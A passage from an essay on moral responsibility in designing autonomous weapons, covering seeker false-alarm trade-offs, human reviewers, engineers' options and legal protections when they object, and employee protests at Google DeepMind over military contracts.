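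1. An artificial agent works only as part of a larger system of people, equipment and customs.
2. Designing it therefore includes deciding which tasks people will do, what they will see and when they can step in.
3. People can exercise responsibility only if the system lets them understand and influence what is happening.
4. So early design decisions can rule out some ways of assigning responsibility later.

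A drone's makers may call it autonomous because it can take off, land and fly between set points in normal conditions, but an operator may still have to take over in abnormal ones. To do that responsibly, she must always know the aircraft's state, which depends on what the designers put on her screen. If they left out a warning that the navigation had drifted, a manual that makes her responsible for navigation errors gives her a duty she can't carry out. Designers can also build in a recorder so that investigators can later work out what happened and who should answer for it.

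Johnson and Noorman complain that questions about responsibility usually come up too late. Engineers had been developing uncrewed aircraft for over fifty years before the discussion of responsibility gained momentum, and by then many decisions were hard to undo.

They also reject the idea that complicated machines inevitably create a responsibility gap. In their view, if an army ever uses a weapon for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, it will be because people decided to trust a learning algorithm without knowing how it would behave, and to go without any practice for assigning responsibility. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the gap is inevitable, but it is less help to a prosecutor. In Sparrow's example of the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps a hundred people each contributed a little to the decision to trust the software, and it may be unfair to try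 any one of them for the killings.

Noorman's *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2014) describes responsibility for military robots as the result of ongoing negotiation among the people involved. That is probably accurate, but negotiation favours people with bargaining power. A contractor has lawyers present when the parties write the contract and the manual, while the sergeant who will approve the strikes may not have joined the army yet. A design can therefore leave the last person to press a button with most of the blame, even though that person had very little control.

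People who did not write the software sometimes settle these matters. Chiodo and co-authors draw attention to integrators, who link the developers of military AI with its users. An integrator who connects a seeker to an army's command system may decide how many alerts an officer receives and in what order, without working on the seeker's code.

### Value-sensitive design, step by step

Value-sensitive design is a method for dealing with such choices deliberately. Designers start from what people value and work down to specifications. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) describes the middle of the process as "value specification", in which designers turn abstract values into norms and norms into requirements. For an armed drone, the whole process might go like this:

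1. List the people the drone will affect. Operators and mechanics are direct stakeholders because they work with it. Bus passengers on the road below are indirect stakeholders, who never touch it but may die because of it.
2. Find out what these people value, through interviews, workshops or research. The passengers value their lives, and the operators may want to make decisions quickly.
3. Turn each value into a norm, which is a property the drone should have. For example, it should very rarely attack a civilian vehicle.
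4. Turn each norm into a requirement that someone can test, such as a limit of two false alarms for every 1,000 civilian vehicles.
5. Test the design, go back to the stakeholders and revise.

Writing out the chain lets anyone follow the links back up. *Responsible Autonomy* (2017) describes each lower item as existing for the sake of the one above it. A manager who wants to relax a limit on false alarms, which looks like a technical detail in a specification, can then see that the limit is there for the bus passengers.

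In *Capability caution in UAV design* (2020), Cawthorne and Devos turned the method into five principles for civilian drones and illustrated them with a Danish healthcare drone. The principles cover the context of use, privacy, jobs and skills, safety and misuse, and the future. The last one includes the question "Should this drone be developed at all?" Engineers usually try to maximize performance, but Cawthorne and Devos want them to decide how much is enough, subject to moral minimums, and to build in limits on payload, range, speed and area of operation. They would leave life-critical decisions to people.

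They also object to manufacturers who call a drone a "platform", as if it were a neutral tool and its cargo were solely the customer's concern. To show how easily uses change, they cite the Cumulus, a farming and mapping drone that became a military reconnaissance drone called the Heidrun.

Some of this advice makes no sense for weapons. Cawthorne and Devos want drones to be as hard as possible to use for carrying bombs, and visible so that nobody feels spied on. Limits on area and range suit weapons much better. A loitering weapon that cannot leave a ten-kilometre stretch of front line can't strike a city behind it, even if its seeker makes mistakes.

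War creates other difficulties. Cawthorne and Devos say that engineers should consider everyone the drone affects, however powerless. But a design team can't invite the residents of an enemy town to a workshop, while the customer paying for the weapon will be there every week. Enemy soldiers are plainly stakeholders too, since they value their lives and the drone exists to kill them. Listing them as stakeholders doesn't settle how much weight designers should give their interest in staying alive, just as the codes' references to "the public" didn't.

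*Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) reports a more basic objection to the method from Noëmi Manders-Huits, who argues that asking stakeholders what they value does not separate genuine moral values from preferences and whims. She and others therefore want designers to add an explicit ethical theory. That would help, but most of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about which theory to choose. A team that agrees with Arkin will require the weapon to have a lower error rate than soldiers, while a team that accepts the dignity objection will not let it select people as targets at all.

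*Responsible Autonomy* is more hopeful, suggesting that designers can combine conflicting values so that everybody benefits. Sometimes they can. A sharper camera, for example, may help a drone find more tanks and hit fewer buses. But once the team has chosen the camera, finding more tanks usually means hitting more buses.

### A hypothetical seeker with two settings

Suppose an army sends drones to attack military vehicles on a road where, of every 1,000 vehicles that pass, 20 are military and 980 are civilian. The drones' seeker has two settings, and for now we assume they attack every vehicle it flags.

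- Setting A flags 90 percent of the military vehicles and 2 percent of the civilian ones.
- Setting B flags 60 percent of the military vehicles and 0.2 percent of the civilian ones.

Under setting A, the drones attack 18 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones. More than half of the attacks are mistakes, even though the error rate is only 2 percent, because there are 49 civilian vehicles for every military one. Under setting B, the drones attack 12 military vehicles and about 2 civilian ones. Choosing A over B means attacking 6 more military vehicles and about 18 more civilian ones.

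Engineers can measure all of this on a test range, but the results don't determine which setting to use, even if everyone on an ethics board accepts them. Anyone who picks A over B accepts about three wrecked civilian vehicles for each additional military one, even if they never calculated the ratio. The seeker can't fly without a setting, so the programmer chooses one if nobody else does.

### How sure is sure enough?

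The same choice arises for a single vehicle. Let *p* be the probability that the vehicle is military, *c1* how bad it would be to attack it wrongly, and *c2* how bad it would be to miss a real target.

If the drone attacks, the attack is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c1*. If it holds fire, the expected cost is *p* × *c2*. Attacking has the lower expected cost when

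(1 − *p*) × *c1* < *p* × *c2*.

Adding *p* × *c1* to both sides gives *c1* < *p* × (*c1* + *c2*). So the rule is to attack only if *p* exceeds *c1*/(*c1* + *c2*).

The threshold for attacking is the lowest acceptable value of *p*, the probability that the target is legitimate. It is 0.9 if a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a missed target, and 0.99 if it is 99 times as bad. An engineer can estimate *p*, but she isn't trained to decide whether the ratio should be 9 or 99.

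Even estimating *p* takes some care, because a seeker's confidence score is not automatically a probability. Engineers have to check that about nine in ten vehicles scored 0.9 are military. The probability also depends on what share of the traffic is military. If 200 of the 1,000 vehicles were military, setting A would flag 180 of them and 16 civilian ones, so about 92 percent of its flags would be right, compared with 48 percent on the original road. The same software could therefore do well in trials near the front and very badly on a quiet road behind it.

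Setting A flags about 24 vehicles that setting B does not, and only about one in four of them is military. Under the rule, attacking them makes sense only if missing a military vehicle is about three times as bad as hitting a civilian one. That judgment would be hard to defend for ordinary supply trucks, but it might be easier to defend if each military vehicle carried a missile that its crew was about to fire at a city.

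About 86 percent of setting B's flags are correct, which is below the 90 percent that the 9-to-1 ratio requires. An official who accepts that ratio should therefore not let the drones attack based on either setting alone. A programmer who chose B because it seemed more cautious would have had no way of knowing this.

Some people deny that anyone may weigh these losses against each other. On their view, no number of destroyed army trucks makes up for a bus full of passengers, so any formula that compares the two is mistaken. They can't express this by making *c1* infinite, because the threshold would then be 1. No seeker is ever completely certain, so the drone would never fire, and neither would a soldier following the same rule. A more plausible version holds that attackers owe civilians a high minimum level of certainty, however valuable the target. This differs morally from weighing losses,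 but somebody still has to enter the minimum in the software.

The law doesn't supply the figure either, because its proportionality rule sets no fixed ratio. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed 45 articles on autonomous weapons from 2013 to 2023. It reported that attempts to translate humanitarian law and rules of engagement into software had mostly failed, and that no practical method existed for reproducing proportionality judgements. Current AI models can probably apply a written rule to a scene much better than the systems those articles describe, but the law still gives them no ratio to apply.

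### Adding a person who checks

Armies often answer such worries by having a person approve each target. Suppose a reviewer looks at every vehicle the seeker flags and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the real targets. The number of civilian vehicles attacked then depends on how many false alarms the reviewer catches.

| Arrangement | Military vehicles attacked, of 20 | Civilian vehicles attacked, of 980 | Share of attacks that are correct |
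|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A, no reviewer | 18 | About 20 | 48% |
| Setting B, no reviewer | 12 | About 2 | 86% |
| Setting A, reviewer rejects 80% of false alarms | About 17 | About 4 | 81% |
| Setting A, reviewer rejects 20% of false alarms | About 17 | About 16 | 52% |

A good reviewer makes setting A much more attractive. Setting A then finds 5 more military vehicles than setting B does without a reviewer, but also about 2 more civilian ones. With a poor reviewer, setting A is hardly better than with no reviewer. Both cases have a human in the loop, and both could arguably satisfy a policy like the American one, which requires appropriate human judgment over force.

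How well reviewers do depends on their skill, but also on designers, who decide how long the picture stays on the screen, how sharp it is and whether approving takes less effort than refusing. Cools and Maathuis warn that people may trust a system too much and accept bad decisions, or trust it too little and constantly override it. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the false alarms under setting A may not catch the same share under setting B. Somebody who sees six real targets for every false one may stop looking hard.

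An ethics board told that "a person checks every target" should ask what share of false alarms that person catches under realistic pressure, and who tested this. That is an engineering question, and the answer has a large effect on how many people die. A programme can easily reach the field without anyone having answered it.

### Finding the choice, recording it and handing it back

A design will contain moral choices even if engineers are told to leave values alone. The objection supports a duty to find those choices, record them and return them to someone entitled to make them.

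The hardest part is finding the design decisions that settle moral questions, because a weapon contains thousands of decisions and most are too minor to bring to a minister. The agreed-facts test helps identify them. A choice is worth returning to a minister if informed people could still disagree about it after seeing the test results, and if it changes who is likely to be hurt, who could stop an attack or who could answer for it. The seeker's setting, the missing antenna and the number of seconds a reviewer gets all qualify.

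A useful record is short and gives the consequences in plain terms, because few officials would understand what they were signing if it read only "Threshold = 0.25". For the hypothetical seeker, it might list that the drone is on setting A, that on a road with 2 percent military traffic it will attack about as many civilian vehicles as military ones, and that choosing A over B means accepting attacks on about three civilian vehicles for each extra military one. It should also name the person who approved the choice and give the conditions that would require a review.

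Only someone who has legal authority over the weapon and can be held to account for the decision is entitled to make it. A contractor's project manager with a March deadline does not qualify. The engineer may have a view about the ratio and can state it when handing the choice over, but it is objectionable for the engineer to make the choice for everyone without telling them.

The argument about codes started from the premise that a state decides on political and moral grounds whether to have these weapons. The seeker example changes the argument somewhat, because a state can buy a weapon without knowing that its design includes a moral decision. Existing codes partly address the problem, since an engineer who must include all relevant information in a report should include the false alarms. But people who read an accurate report of error rates may still not know that another setting was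 available. A rule requiring engineers to disclose such choices would not settle whether to build the weapon, and it would be consistent with what codes already do.

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations* (Chateigner, 2026) proposes institutions that could support such a duty. Chateigner argues that responsibility for military AI is spread among designers, operators and policymakers until it is hard to locate. His remedies include named accountability roles, tiered deployment thresholds, and hostile audits using tests that the makers haven't seen. Secret tests would matter for the seeker because a company that knew which 1,000 vehicles the army would use could tune the software to them. Chateigner considers eight cases from 1988 to 2025 and concludes that each remedy addresses a kind of failure that has happened, though none is enough alone. Because the right safeguard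 is easier to identify after an accident, the cases are better evidence that these remedies are relevant than that they would have worked.

### Five principles and a whaling ship

The German defence electronics company HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB made a serious attempt to apply ethical requirements to military AI in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025). They reduced earlier lists of principles from the Pentagon, NATO and academic writers to five: traceability, proportionality, governability, responsibility and reliability. They then applied these to scenarios in which AI advises an officer, who alone makes the decisions.

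In the first scenario, a submarine scans the surface through its periscope. The software labels two ships as civilian but can't classify a third. It warns the officer and shows how each possible mistake could harm the submarine or civilians. The officer clicks to acknowledge the warning, and the system logs the click. A heat map then shows which parts of the ship led the software towards a military label. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon on the bow and orders the submarine to dive out of the ship's way.

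The team picked a photograph of a real whaling ship to test the classifier. The classifier gave 28 percent to "training ship", a mostly civilian class, and 20 percent to "patrol boat", a military one. The team concluded that the scores were too close for a clear decision and that a person should check the image.

That was sensible, but the classifier had 20 classes, and more than half of its total confidence was spread over the other 18, so the two scores are not the probabilities that the ship is civilian or military. To estimate *p*, the team would have had to add up the scores for all the military classes and then check the total against real ships. Whaling ships were also apparently missing from the training data, so none of the classes was right.

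In a second scenario, cameras around a military camp detect a group of people approaching on foot and a truck driving towards the gate. A closer view shows that the people on foot are children playing and the people on the truck are armed. The system suggests having the local police lead the children away and recommends stronger measures against the truck. The officer can act before the system makes a suggestion, or wait for more information.

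Much of this is good design, and it is a large improvement on a seeker that attacks according to a hidden default. The officer sees how uncertain the software is, can overrule it, and gets more information than a red box around a ship. The team also accepts that the engineers who develop the AI share some of the responsibility with the officer.

But HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB still leave out the hardest choice. Under reliability, they call for "adequate false alarm rates" without giving a figure, which doesn't help anyone choose between settings A and B, since these differ mainly in their false alarm rates. The team may have had a good reason, because the right rate for a submarine differs from the right rate for a camp, and a company shouldn't set it for a navy. In that case, it would be more useful to require a named official to set the rate before the system goes into service.

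The team is wrong to say that asking the user for feedback "guarantees" proportionality in the submarine case, because the reviewer who catches only a fifth of the false alarms still gives feedback on all of them. The logged click has a similar weakness, since it proves that the officer clicked but not that the officer thought about the warning. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) distinguishes more generally between being able to trace a decision and someone being accountable for it.

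### Schwarz's objection

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, would probably find this exercise too narrow. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026), she criticised the effort that goes into making "responsible" military AI by design. She grants that this work is important but says it mostly concerns compliance with humanitarian law and other legal requirements. Since an act can be lawful and still wrong, she thinks rallying around "responsible AI" risks "hollowing out" what it means to think ethically about these weapons.

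Her argument begins with the origin of the word "responsibility", which comes from Latin words for pledging in return. Being responsible therefore means answering to somebody. It is a relation between people, in which those subjected to force count as human beings and not as data points. A requirement such as "log each user interaction" includes no such relation, so an engineer can meet it fully without thinking about the people on the boat.

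This is a fair warning about the duty to record and return choices. An official who signs off on a 9-to-1 ratio every month could come to think that signing is all morality requires. The formula makes this easier because it represents dead passengers as *c1*. Leaving the ratio unrecorded is worse, though. Setting A contains the same trade-off between buses and army trucks whether or not anyone records it, and citizens and members of parliament can only object to a trade-off they know about. The choice should still be handed over, but Schwarz's point is a reason to describe its consequences in terms of people.

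Her argument is stronger on the questions that no requirement covers. She wants people to ask not only how to make instruments of violence legally compliant, but whether what they are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future. A team could record every threshold in a drone correctly and never consider the second question. Cawthorne and Devos include a similar question in their list, but a company with a contract to build a weapon is unlikely to let its designers answer no on the customer's behalf.

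Schwarz (2024), in *The (im)possibility of responsible military AI governance*, pointed out that current AI systems depend on constant revision and never reach a final form. An official who approved setting A in January approved an error rate of 2 percent. If the company retrains the seeker in March on new pictures from the front, the setting may keep its name but have a different error rate. In that case, the official's approval no longer applies to the weapon the army is using. The engineers who retrain the seeker are the first to know it has changed, so they have to repeat the measurements and take the choice back to the official before the new version flies.

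## What an engineer can do when the code gives no answer

Suppose the engineer who retrained the seeker takes its new error rates back to the official, who approves them. She has now done what her code requires. She may still think that the army should not have the drone, or that no machine should pick a target, but the code gives no guidance on whether she should keep working on the drone.

When an engineer's code gives no answer, ordinary morality still applies to her, since the code only adds to it. She is in the same position as anyone else whose work may get people killed. Disagreement among thoughtful people about the weapon doesn't excuse her from deciding, because carrying on is as much a choice as stopping. Her decision covers only her own actions and gives her no authority over the army or over a colleague who reaches the opposite answer. Even *The Sniper and the Psychopath*, a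 philosophical defence of the weapons industry, argues that codes and laws sometimes need supplementing with more general moral reflection.

### The "guns for hire" view

The philosopher Deborah Johnson describes a "guns for hire" view that leaves engineers nothing to decide. On this view, they should offer their skills to whoever will pay, presumably as long as the work is legal. Samuel Florman, an American engineer and author, comes close to holding it. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, he compares engineers to a surgeon whose patient has spent his life making the surgeon miserable and will go on doing so if he lives. Nobody else can operate. Most people think the surgeon must put personal feelings aside and save him. Florman thinks engineers have a similar duty when society asks for their work.

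The best argument for this view is that if a few hundred specialists could stop a democracy from arming itself, they would hold a power that voters never gave them. But one engineer's refusal rarely stops anything, because the army can hire someone else, whereas the patient dies if the surgeon walks away. A weapon also does harm when it works as intended, while an operation hurts nobody. And the view gives the same advice to whoever programmed the Molniya as to a Ukrainian programmer defending Zaporizhzhia, provided that each obeys the local law.

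### Just war theory for arms engineers

Fichtelberg (2006) argues that engineers in the arms industry should follow the same moral tradition that officers study, just war theory. It has rules about when a state may go to war and rules about how anyone may fight. His argument has four steps:

1. The rules bind people who take part in making war, whether or not they wear a uniform.
2. A duty to an employer is real but weaker, so "I was just doing my job" excuses an engineer no more than "following orders" excuses a soldier.
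3. Someone who knowingly helps with a wrong shares responsibility for it, as an accessory does in criminal law.
4. So engineers must apply the rules to their choice of employer and to what they design.

He calls this "second order responsibility". When choosing an employer, an engineer should ask whether the company sells to aggressive governments or makes war more likely in some other way. Defensive technology can also make war more likely, by making leaders feel invincible.

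An engineer choosing what to design should consider where the weapon falls on a moral scale. Fichtelberg puts chemical, biological and nuclear weapons at one end, because he thinks nobody can use them morally and nobody should build them. "Morally mixed" weapons such as napalm, flamethrowers and landmines come next, as they have rare legitimate uses. An engineer who designs a normal weapon is not responsible if soldiers turn it on civilians.

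This helps an engineer much more than telling her to follow her conscience. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles looks like a normal weapon, while a drone that searches a town for anyone who resembles a fighter looks more like a landmine, because most of the places where an army might use it contain civilians. Fichtelberg admits that he has no procedure for deciding the cases in between, and answering his questions about employers takes political knowledge that an engineer may not have. The comparison with an accessory is also limited, because the man in his example loads a gun knowing that it will kill an innocent person, while most arms engineers know only that somebody will probably misuse what they make.

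### Forge's case against all weapons design

The Australian philosopher John Forge thinks that this lesser knowledge is enough to condemn the work. He set out his case against Jai Galliott, who has worked on the subject for military forces, in a published exchange, Galliott and Forge (2021), in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. It runs roughly like this:

1. Harming people is wrong unless it prevents at least as much harm.
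2. The same goes for giving others the means to harm.
3. Other people can copy a weapon's design, in other countries and decades later.
4. So a designer can never have good reason to believe that her weapon will have only justified uses.
5. So designing weapons is always wrong.

Forge accepts that Soviet factories were right to build T-34 tanks to fight the Germans, because they were supplying particular tanks for a particular war. But other tanks of the same design helped to suppress an East German uprising in 1953 and the Hungarian revolution in 1956. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* makes the same point about the AK-47, that a rifle's design outlasts the rifles themselves. This applies even more to autonomous weapons, since anyone can copy target-recognition software in seconds without a factory.

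The argument goes wrong between the first step and the fourth. The first permits harm that prevents at least as much harm, so it depends on the balance between the two. The fourth requires a guarantee about every use, which nobody could give for any weapon. The designers of the T-34 might reasonably have expected it to prevent more harm than it caused, even knowing that someone would misuse it. Forge could answer that nobody can estimate the balance over fifty years. That objection is serious for a cheap drone that any armed group can copy, but less so for a missile-defence gun that only a navy would want.

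Galliott objects that cars kill people too, and nobody tells engineers to stop designing them. Forge replies, persuasively, that killing is a weapon's primary purpose but not a car's. They disagree more deeply about people who fail to prevent harm. Forge doesn't think they are blameworthy, so on his view an engineer whose city is under bombardment does nothing wrong by declining to work on air defence. Many people would find that hard to accept. Galliott holds that the more power people have to reduce harm, the more they ought to do so, for example by building seekers that recognise a Red Cross symbol and abort the strike. But he also suggests that a designer may act wrongly by refusing work that everyone else has approved and requires of her. Public approval doesn't make a weapon right, and his suggestion comes close to the guns-for-hire view again.

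### "Someone else will do it"

An engineer who accepts that a weapon is wrong may still think her refusal to work on it would change nothing. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen calls the equivalent defence of arms sales the inconsequence argument. After Hong Kong's police used British tear gas on protesters in 2014, the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called the gas's origin a "rather immaterial point", since the police could have bought it from the United States.

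The argument is a poor excuse, partly because it is often false. An additional supplier can lower the price and let the buyer afford more. Buyers also usually have a reason for choosing one supplier over the rest, so Christensen thinks sellers should presume that a sale makes a difference until they have evidence that it doesn't. The same applies to jobs, since a company that picked this engineer from forty applicants presumably thought she would do the work better or sooner.

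Sometimes, though, the replacement would be just as good. Christensen borrows an example from the philosopher Victor Tadros. A soldier is about to kill a villager, and a traveller named Jim is offered jellybeans to do it instead. The villager would be no worse off, but it seems plainly wrong for Jim to accept. Christensen notes that Jim would intend to kill, while many arms sellers only foresee that someone may kill with what they sell. A weapons engineer falls between the two, because she intends the weapon to be able to kill but doesn't choose the victims.

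The effect of refusing a job is hard to work out. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, starts by comparing yourself with the person who would take the job instead. But that person leaves another job, which someone else then fills, and so on down a chain. If the drone company replaces our engineer with one from a maker of heart monitors, her refusal does some harm to heart patients. Refusals can also add up. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of teaching notes, describes the philosopher Jonathan Glover's idea of spirals, in which an act that seems to make no difference encourages others to follow. One resignation may make the next one easier. Glover also points out that it can be unfair not to do your part, even when your part makes no difference.

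### Sharing the blame, and doing good from inside

Hundreds of people may work on one drone, but their number does not reduce the blame each one bears. If five people push a car off a cliff with someone inside, each has taken part in a killing. Forge holds that blame comes in degrees but responsibility does not, which seems roughly right. A contributor's blame depends on what she knew, how closely her part is connected with the harm and how easily she could have declined. The programmer who sets the threshold for attacking is in a different position from a subcontractor's engineer who designs a battery and has no idea where it will go. Fichtelberg does not settle such cases or say how far an engineer must go to find out where her work will be used.

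An engineer may decide to stay because she can do more good inside the programme, as the NSPE board suggested to Engineer Z. If she leaves, the company may hire someone who doesn't notice that the seeker confuses ambulances with trucks. This argument is strongest when she has authority over something important, such as the trials, and when the army will field the drone with or without her. It is weaker if her real objection is to machines choosing targets, because better trials would not resolve that objection and her work would help the drone do more of what she thinks is wrong.

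An engineer can keep believing that she is a good influence on a project without any evidence. She can guard against this by writing down what she hopes to change and by what date, and showing it to a friend outside the company. For example, if she hoped to persuade her manager to add trials in fog by June and that hasn't happened, she has some evidence that she has less influence than she thought.

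### The options, from cheapest to dearest

| Option | What speaks for it | What it risks | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the work | The weapon may protect people, and she can build it carefully | Sharing responsibility for uses she thinks wrong | She needs none |
| Accept with conditions | She can stay off the part she objects to, such as target selection | The employer may move her later | Whatever her contract gives her |
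| Dissent inside | Managers hear the objection while they can still act on it | A bad review, or months without an answer | Good for reports of illegality or danger, poor for moral objections |
| Ask for a transfer | She keeps her job and stops contributing directly | The employer may say no and now knows her views | Some, if the objection rests on religion or a similar belief |
| Refuse | The employer must replace her or change the work | Dismissal | As for a transfer, and better if the work is illegal |
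| Report outside | People with authority learn of a danger the company has hidden | Her career, and prosecution if she reveals secrets | Strong but narrow |
| Resign | She stops contributing and may be freer to speak | Her income and her influence | Very little, apart from unemployment benefit in some cases |

The order is only rough. An engineer with savings and three job offers may find it easier to resign than to spend a year arguing, while one whose visa depends on her employer may find even a transfer request dangerous. Conditions are most useful when the engineer can check them herself. She will know at once if her manager breaks a written promise to keep her off target selection, but she can't see from her desk whether a person really reviews every strike.

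American and British law give much more protection to people who report wrongdoing than to people who object to lawful work. American employers can generally dismiss staff for any reason that no law or contract forbids. A federal statute bars defence contractors from punishing employees who report gross waste, a violation of law connected with the contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers reports to Congress, an inspector general or certain managers, but not to a newspaper. Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who disclose crimes, breaches of legal duties or dangers to health and safety, unless the disclosure is itself a crime, as it may be with official secrets. An engineer should therefore take legal advice before she reports anything outside her company, because her protection depends on whom she tells.

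These laws could help an engineer whose company hides a fault in a weapon's seeker, but not one who objects to a lawful weapon that works as intended, because that engineer has no wrongdoing to report.

An engineer's code is unlikely to protect her if she is dismissed for refusing weapons work. In 1980 New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled against Grace Pierce, a doctor who had objected on ethical grounds to developing a drug that contained saccharin. The court held that a professional code can sometimes support a claim for wrongful dismissal, but only if it expresses a clear public policy. An engineer who relied on a code that doesn't mention weapons would probably lose too.

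Discrimination laws offer more protection to engineers who refuse work or ask for a transfer. American employers must accommodate religious beliefs, including moral beliefs held as strongly as religious ones, unless this would impose a substantial burden on the business. Britain's Equality Act 2010 also covers philosophical beliefs, and pacifism would probably qualify. But the belief must be more than an opinion based on the present state of information. The objection that today's seekers make too many mistakes is such an opinion. An engineer who believes that no machine should ever decide to kill a person has a stronger claim, but could still lose.

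American law has also helped someone who resigned over weapons. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, worked in an Indiana foundry until his employer moved him to a department that made tank turrets. He quit, and the state refused him unemployment benefit, but the Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 1981. Thomas was willing to produce steel that might later go into weapons but not the turrets themselves, and the court held that judges should not call that line unreasonable. His victory depended on his religion, so an engineer with secular objections can't count on the same result.

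### What engineers say they would do

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey from September and October 2019 of researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 answered at least part of it. Each respondent saw two of three military uses of AI, chosen at random, and said whether researchers in their country should work on them.

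| Use | Strongly opposed |
|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | 20% |
| Military logistics | 6% |

Most of the researchers surveyed had no strong objection to working for the military as such. Of those who opposed work on autonomous weapons, 75 percent said they would avoid it themselves if their own organisation took it on, and 42 percent said they would resign or threaten to, which was 31 percent of all respondents. A quarter said they would speak out publicly.

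These figures are better evidence of what researchers thought than of what they would do. Threatening to resign is much easier than resigning, and the survey counted both together. University researchers were more likely to answer, but were probably less likely than industry researchers to face the choice. The respondents also answered before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which changed some people's minds about arms.

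A questionnaire on military work circulated in the engineering departments of many British universities but received only 15 replies, from several countries. Thirteen respondents said that ethical issues had affected their choice of career, and two had explicitly avoided or declined military work. They objected most to cluster bombs and landmines, and more of them refused to maintain weapons than to do research on them. Ten strongly supported requiring ethical approval for weapons research, which most organisations require only for research on people and animals. Since people with strong views are more likely to answer, the replies don't show how common these opinions are among engineers.

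### Google, from Project Maven to the classified contract

Engineers can act together, as Google's employees did in 2018 when they learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Between 3,000 and 4,000 of them, depending on the account, signed a petition against it, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In June it published AI principles in which it pledged not to build weapons, though it remained willing to do other military work. Of the researchers Zhang and colleagues surveyed a year later, 59 percent supported the withdrawal and 9 percent opposed it.

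Maven continued with other contractors, including Palantir, so the employees did not deprive the Pentagon of the technology. They did change what their own company would do for six years and eight months. Google had written the pledge itself and could remove it without anyone's permission. It did so in February 2025, as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* recounts. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, co-wrote a blog post arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI.

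Protest had also become riskier by then. Google dismissed dozens of people in 2024 after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud-computing contract with Israel. In August 2025 Microsoft dismissed four employees after protests against its work for the Israeli military. A month later it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit. It is hard to tell how much the protesters contributed to that decision, because The Guardian had reported in early August, before the dismissals, that the unit was using the services for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

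In 2026 Google negotiated a contract to supply its Gemini models for classified military work. About 600 employees reportedly opposed it (Kanchwala, 2026, *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*). In a letter, staff asked the company to reject all classified work because they saw no other way to guarantee that Google would not become associated with inhumane uses. Google signed in late April, and on 1 May the Pentagon named it among eight companies with agreements for classified networks (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*).

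The contract allows "any lawful government purpose". According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a BBC report, it rules out autonomous weapons only if they lack appropriate human oversight and control. The restriction's effect therefore depends largely on who decides what is appropriate. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote publicly that Google had accepted it could not veto uses and had agreed to modify its safety filters at the government's request.

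*Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes in detail how Turner had spent two months trying to stop the deal. In a shorter version under his pen name, turntrout, he explains that he wrote 25 pages of alternative contract terms and oversight arrangements, which a military-law expert praised. He took the proposal to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and then to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. They never got back to him. In an article for Transformer, he recalls learning of the deal from a group chat at 11:45 one night. Few engineers will have such access to the people in charge, so his failure counts against the claim that dissenters do more good inside a company. He did persuade Dean to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused similar terms.

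Hassabis and Dean pledged in 2018 not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner argued that signatories should explain themselves, renounce the pledge or leave. Dean left some weeks after Turner's essay, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, appeared, but Turner added a note acknowledging that no public information connects Dean's departure with the contract.

Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director also resigned in June over the military contracts. In October two more researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left DeepMind. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity through power grids. The day after news of the contract, she stopped working, using a combination of sick leave and holiday.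 Her case shows how a general-purpose technology can change the moral position of someone who never applied for a weapons job.

Liguori told the BBC that in principle her contract forbids her to criticise Google for the rest of her life, and that colleagues feared for their careers if they spoke up. Google replied that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

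None of this had ended the contract by late October. Fortune (2026) judged that employees' power had declined since Maven. One likely reason is that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had all accepted similar terms, which gave the Pentagon more suppliers and left engineers who quit Google over the contract with fewer alternatives. The protests may have contributed to the clause on autonomous weapons, but nobody outside the negotiations can easily tell.

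In May 2026, DeepMind's staff in Britain began a bid to form what would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory (Nolan, 2026). If they succeed, they could try to negotiate a right to refuse military work and have it written into individual employment contracts. Google could not then remove that right as easily as it removed the pledge, but it could still assign the work to someone else.

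## Who can set limits on autonomous weapons: states, courts and suppliers

Even if DeepMind's staff win a right to refuse military work, the Pentagon can buy the same work elsewhere. A limit that covers more than one engineer's job has to come from someone with power over the weapon, the law or the supply of technology. States, courts and suppliers each have some of that power but can settle only certain questions.

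| Body | What it can settle | How | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government's weapons lawyers | Whether using a new weapon would break existing law | A legal review before the army adopts it | Stop a lawful weapon |
| A defence department | Which approvals its own weapons need, and how much human judgement | Internal directives | Bind other countries or its own future leaders |
| States acting together | What the law should forbid | A treaty | Bind a country that does not join |
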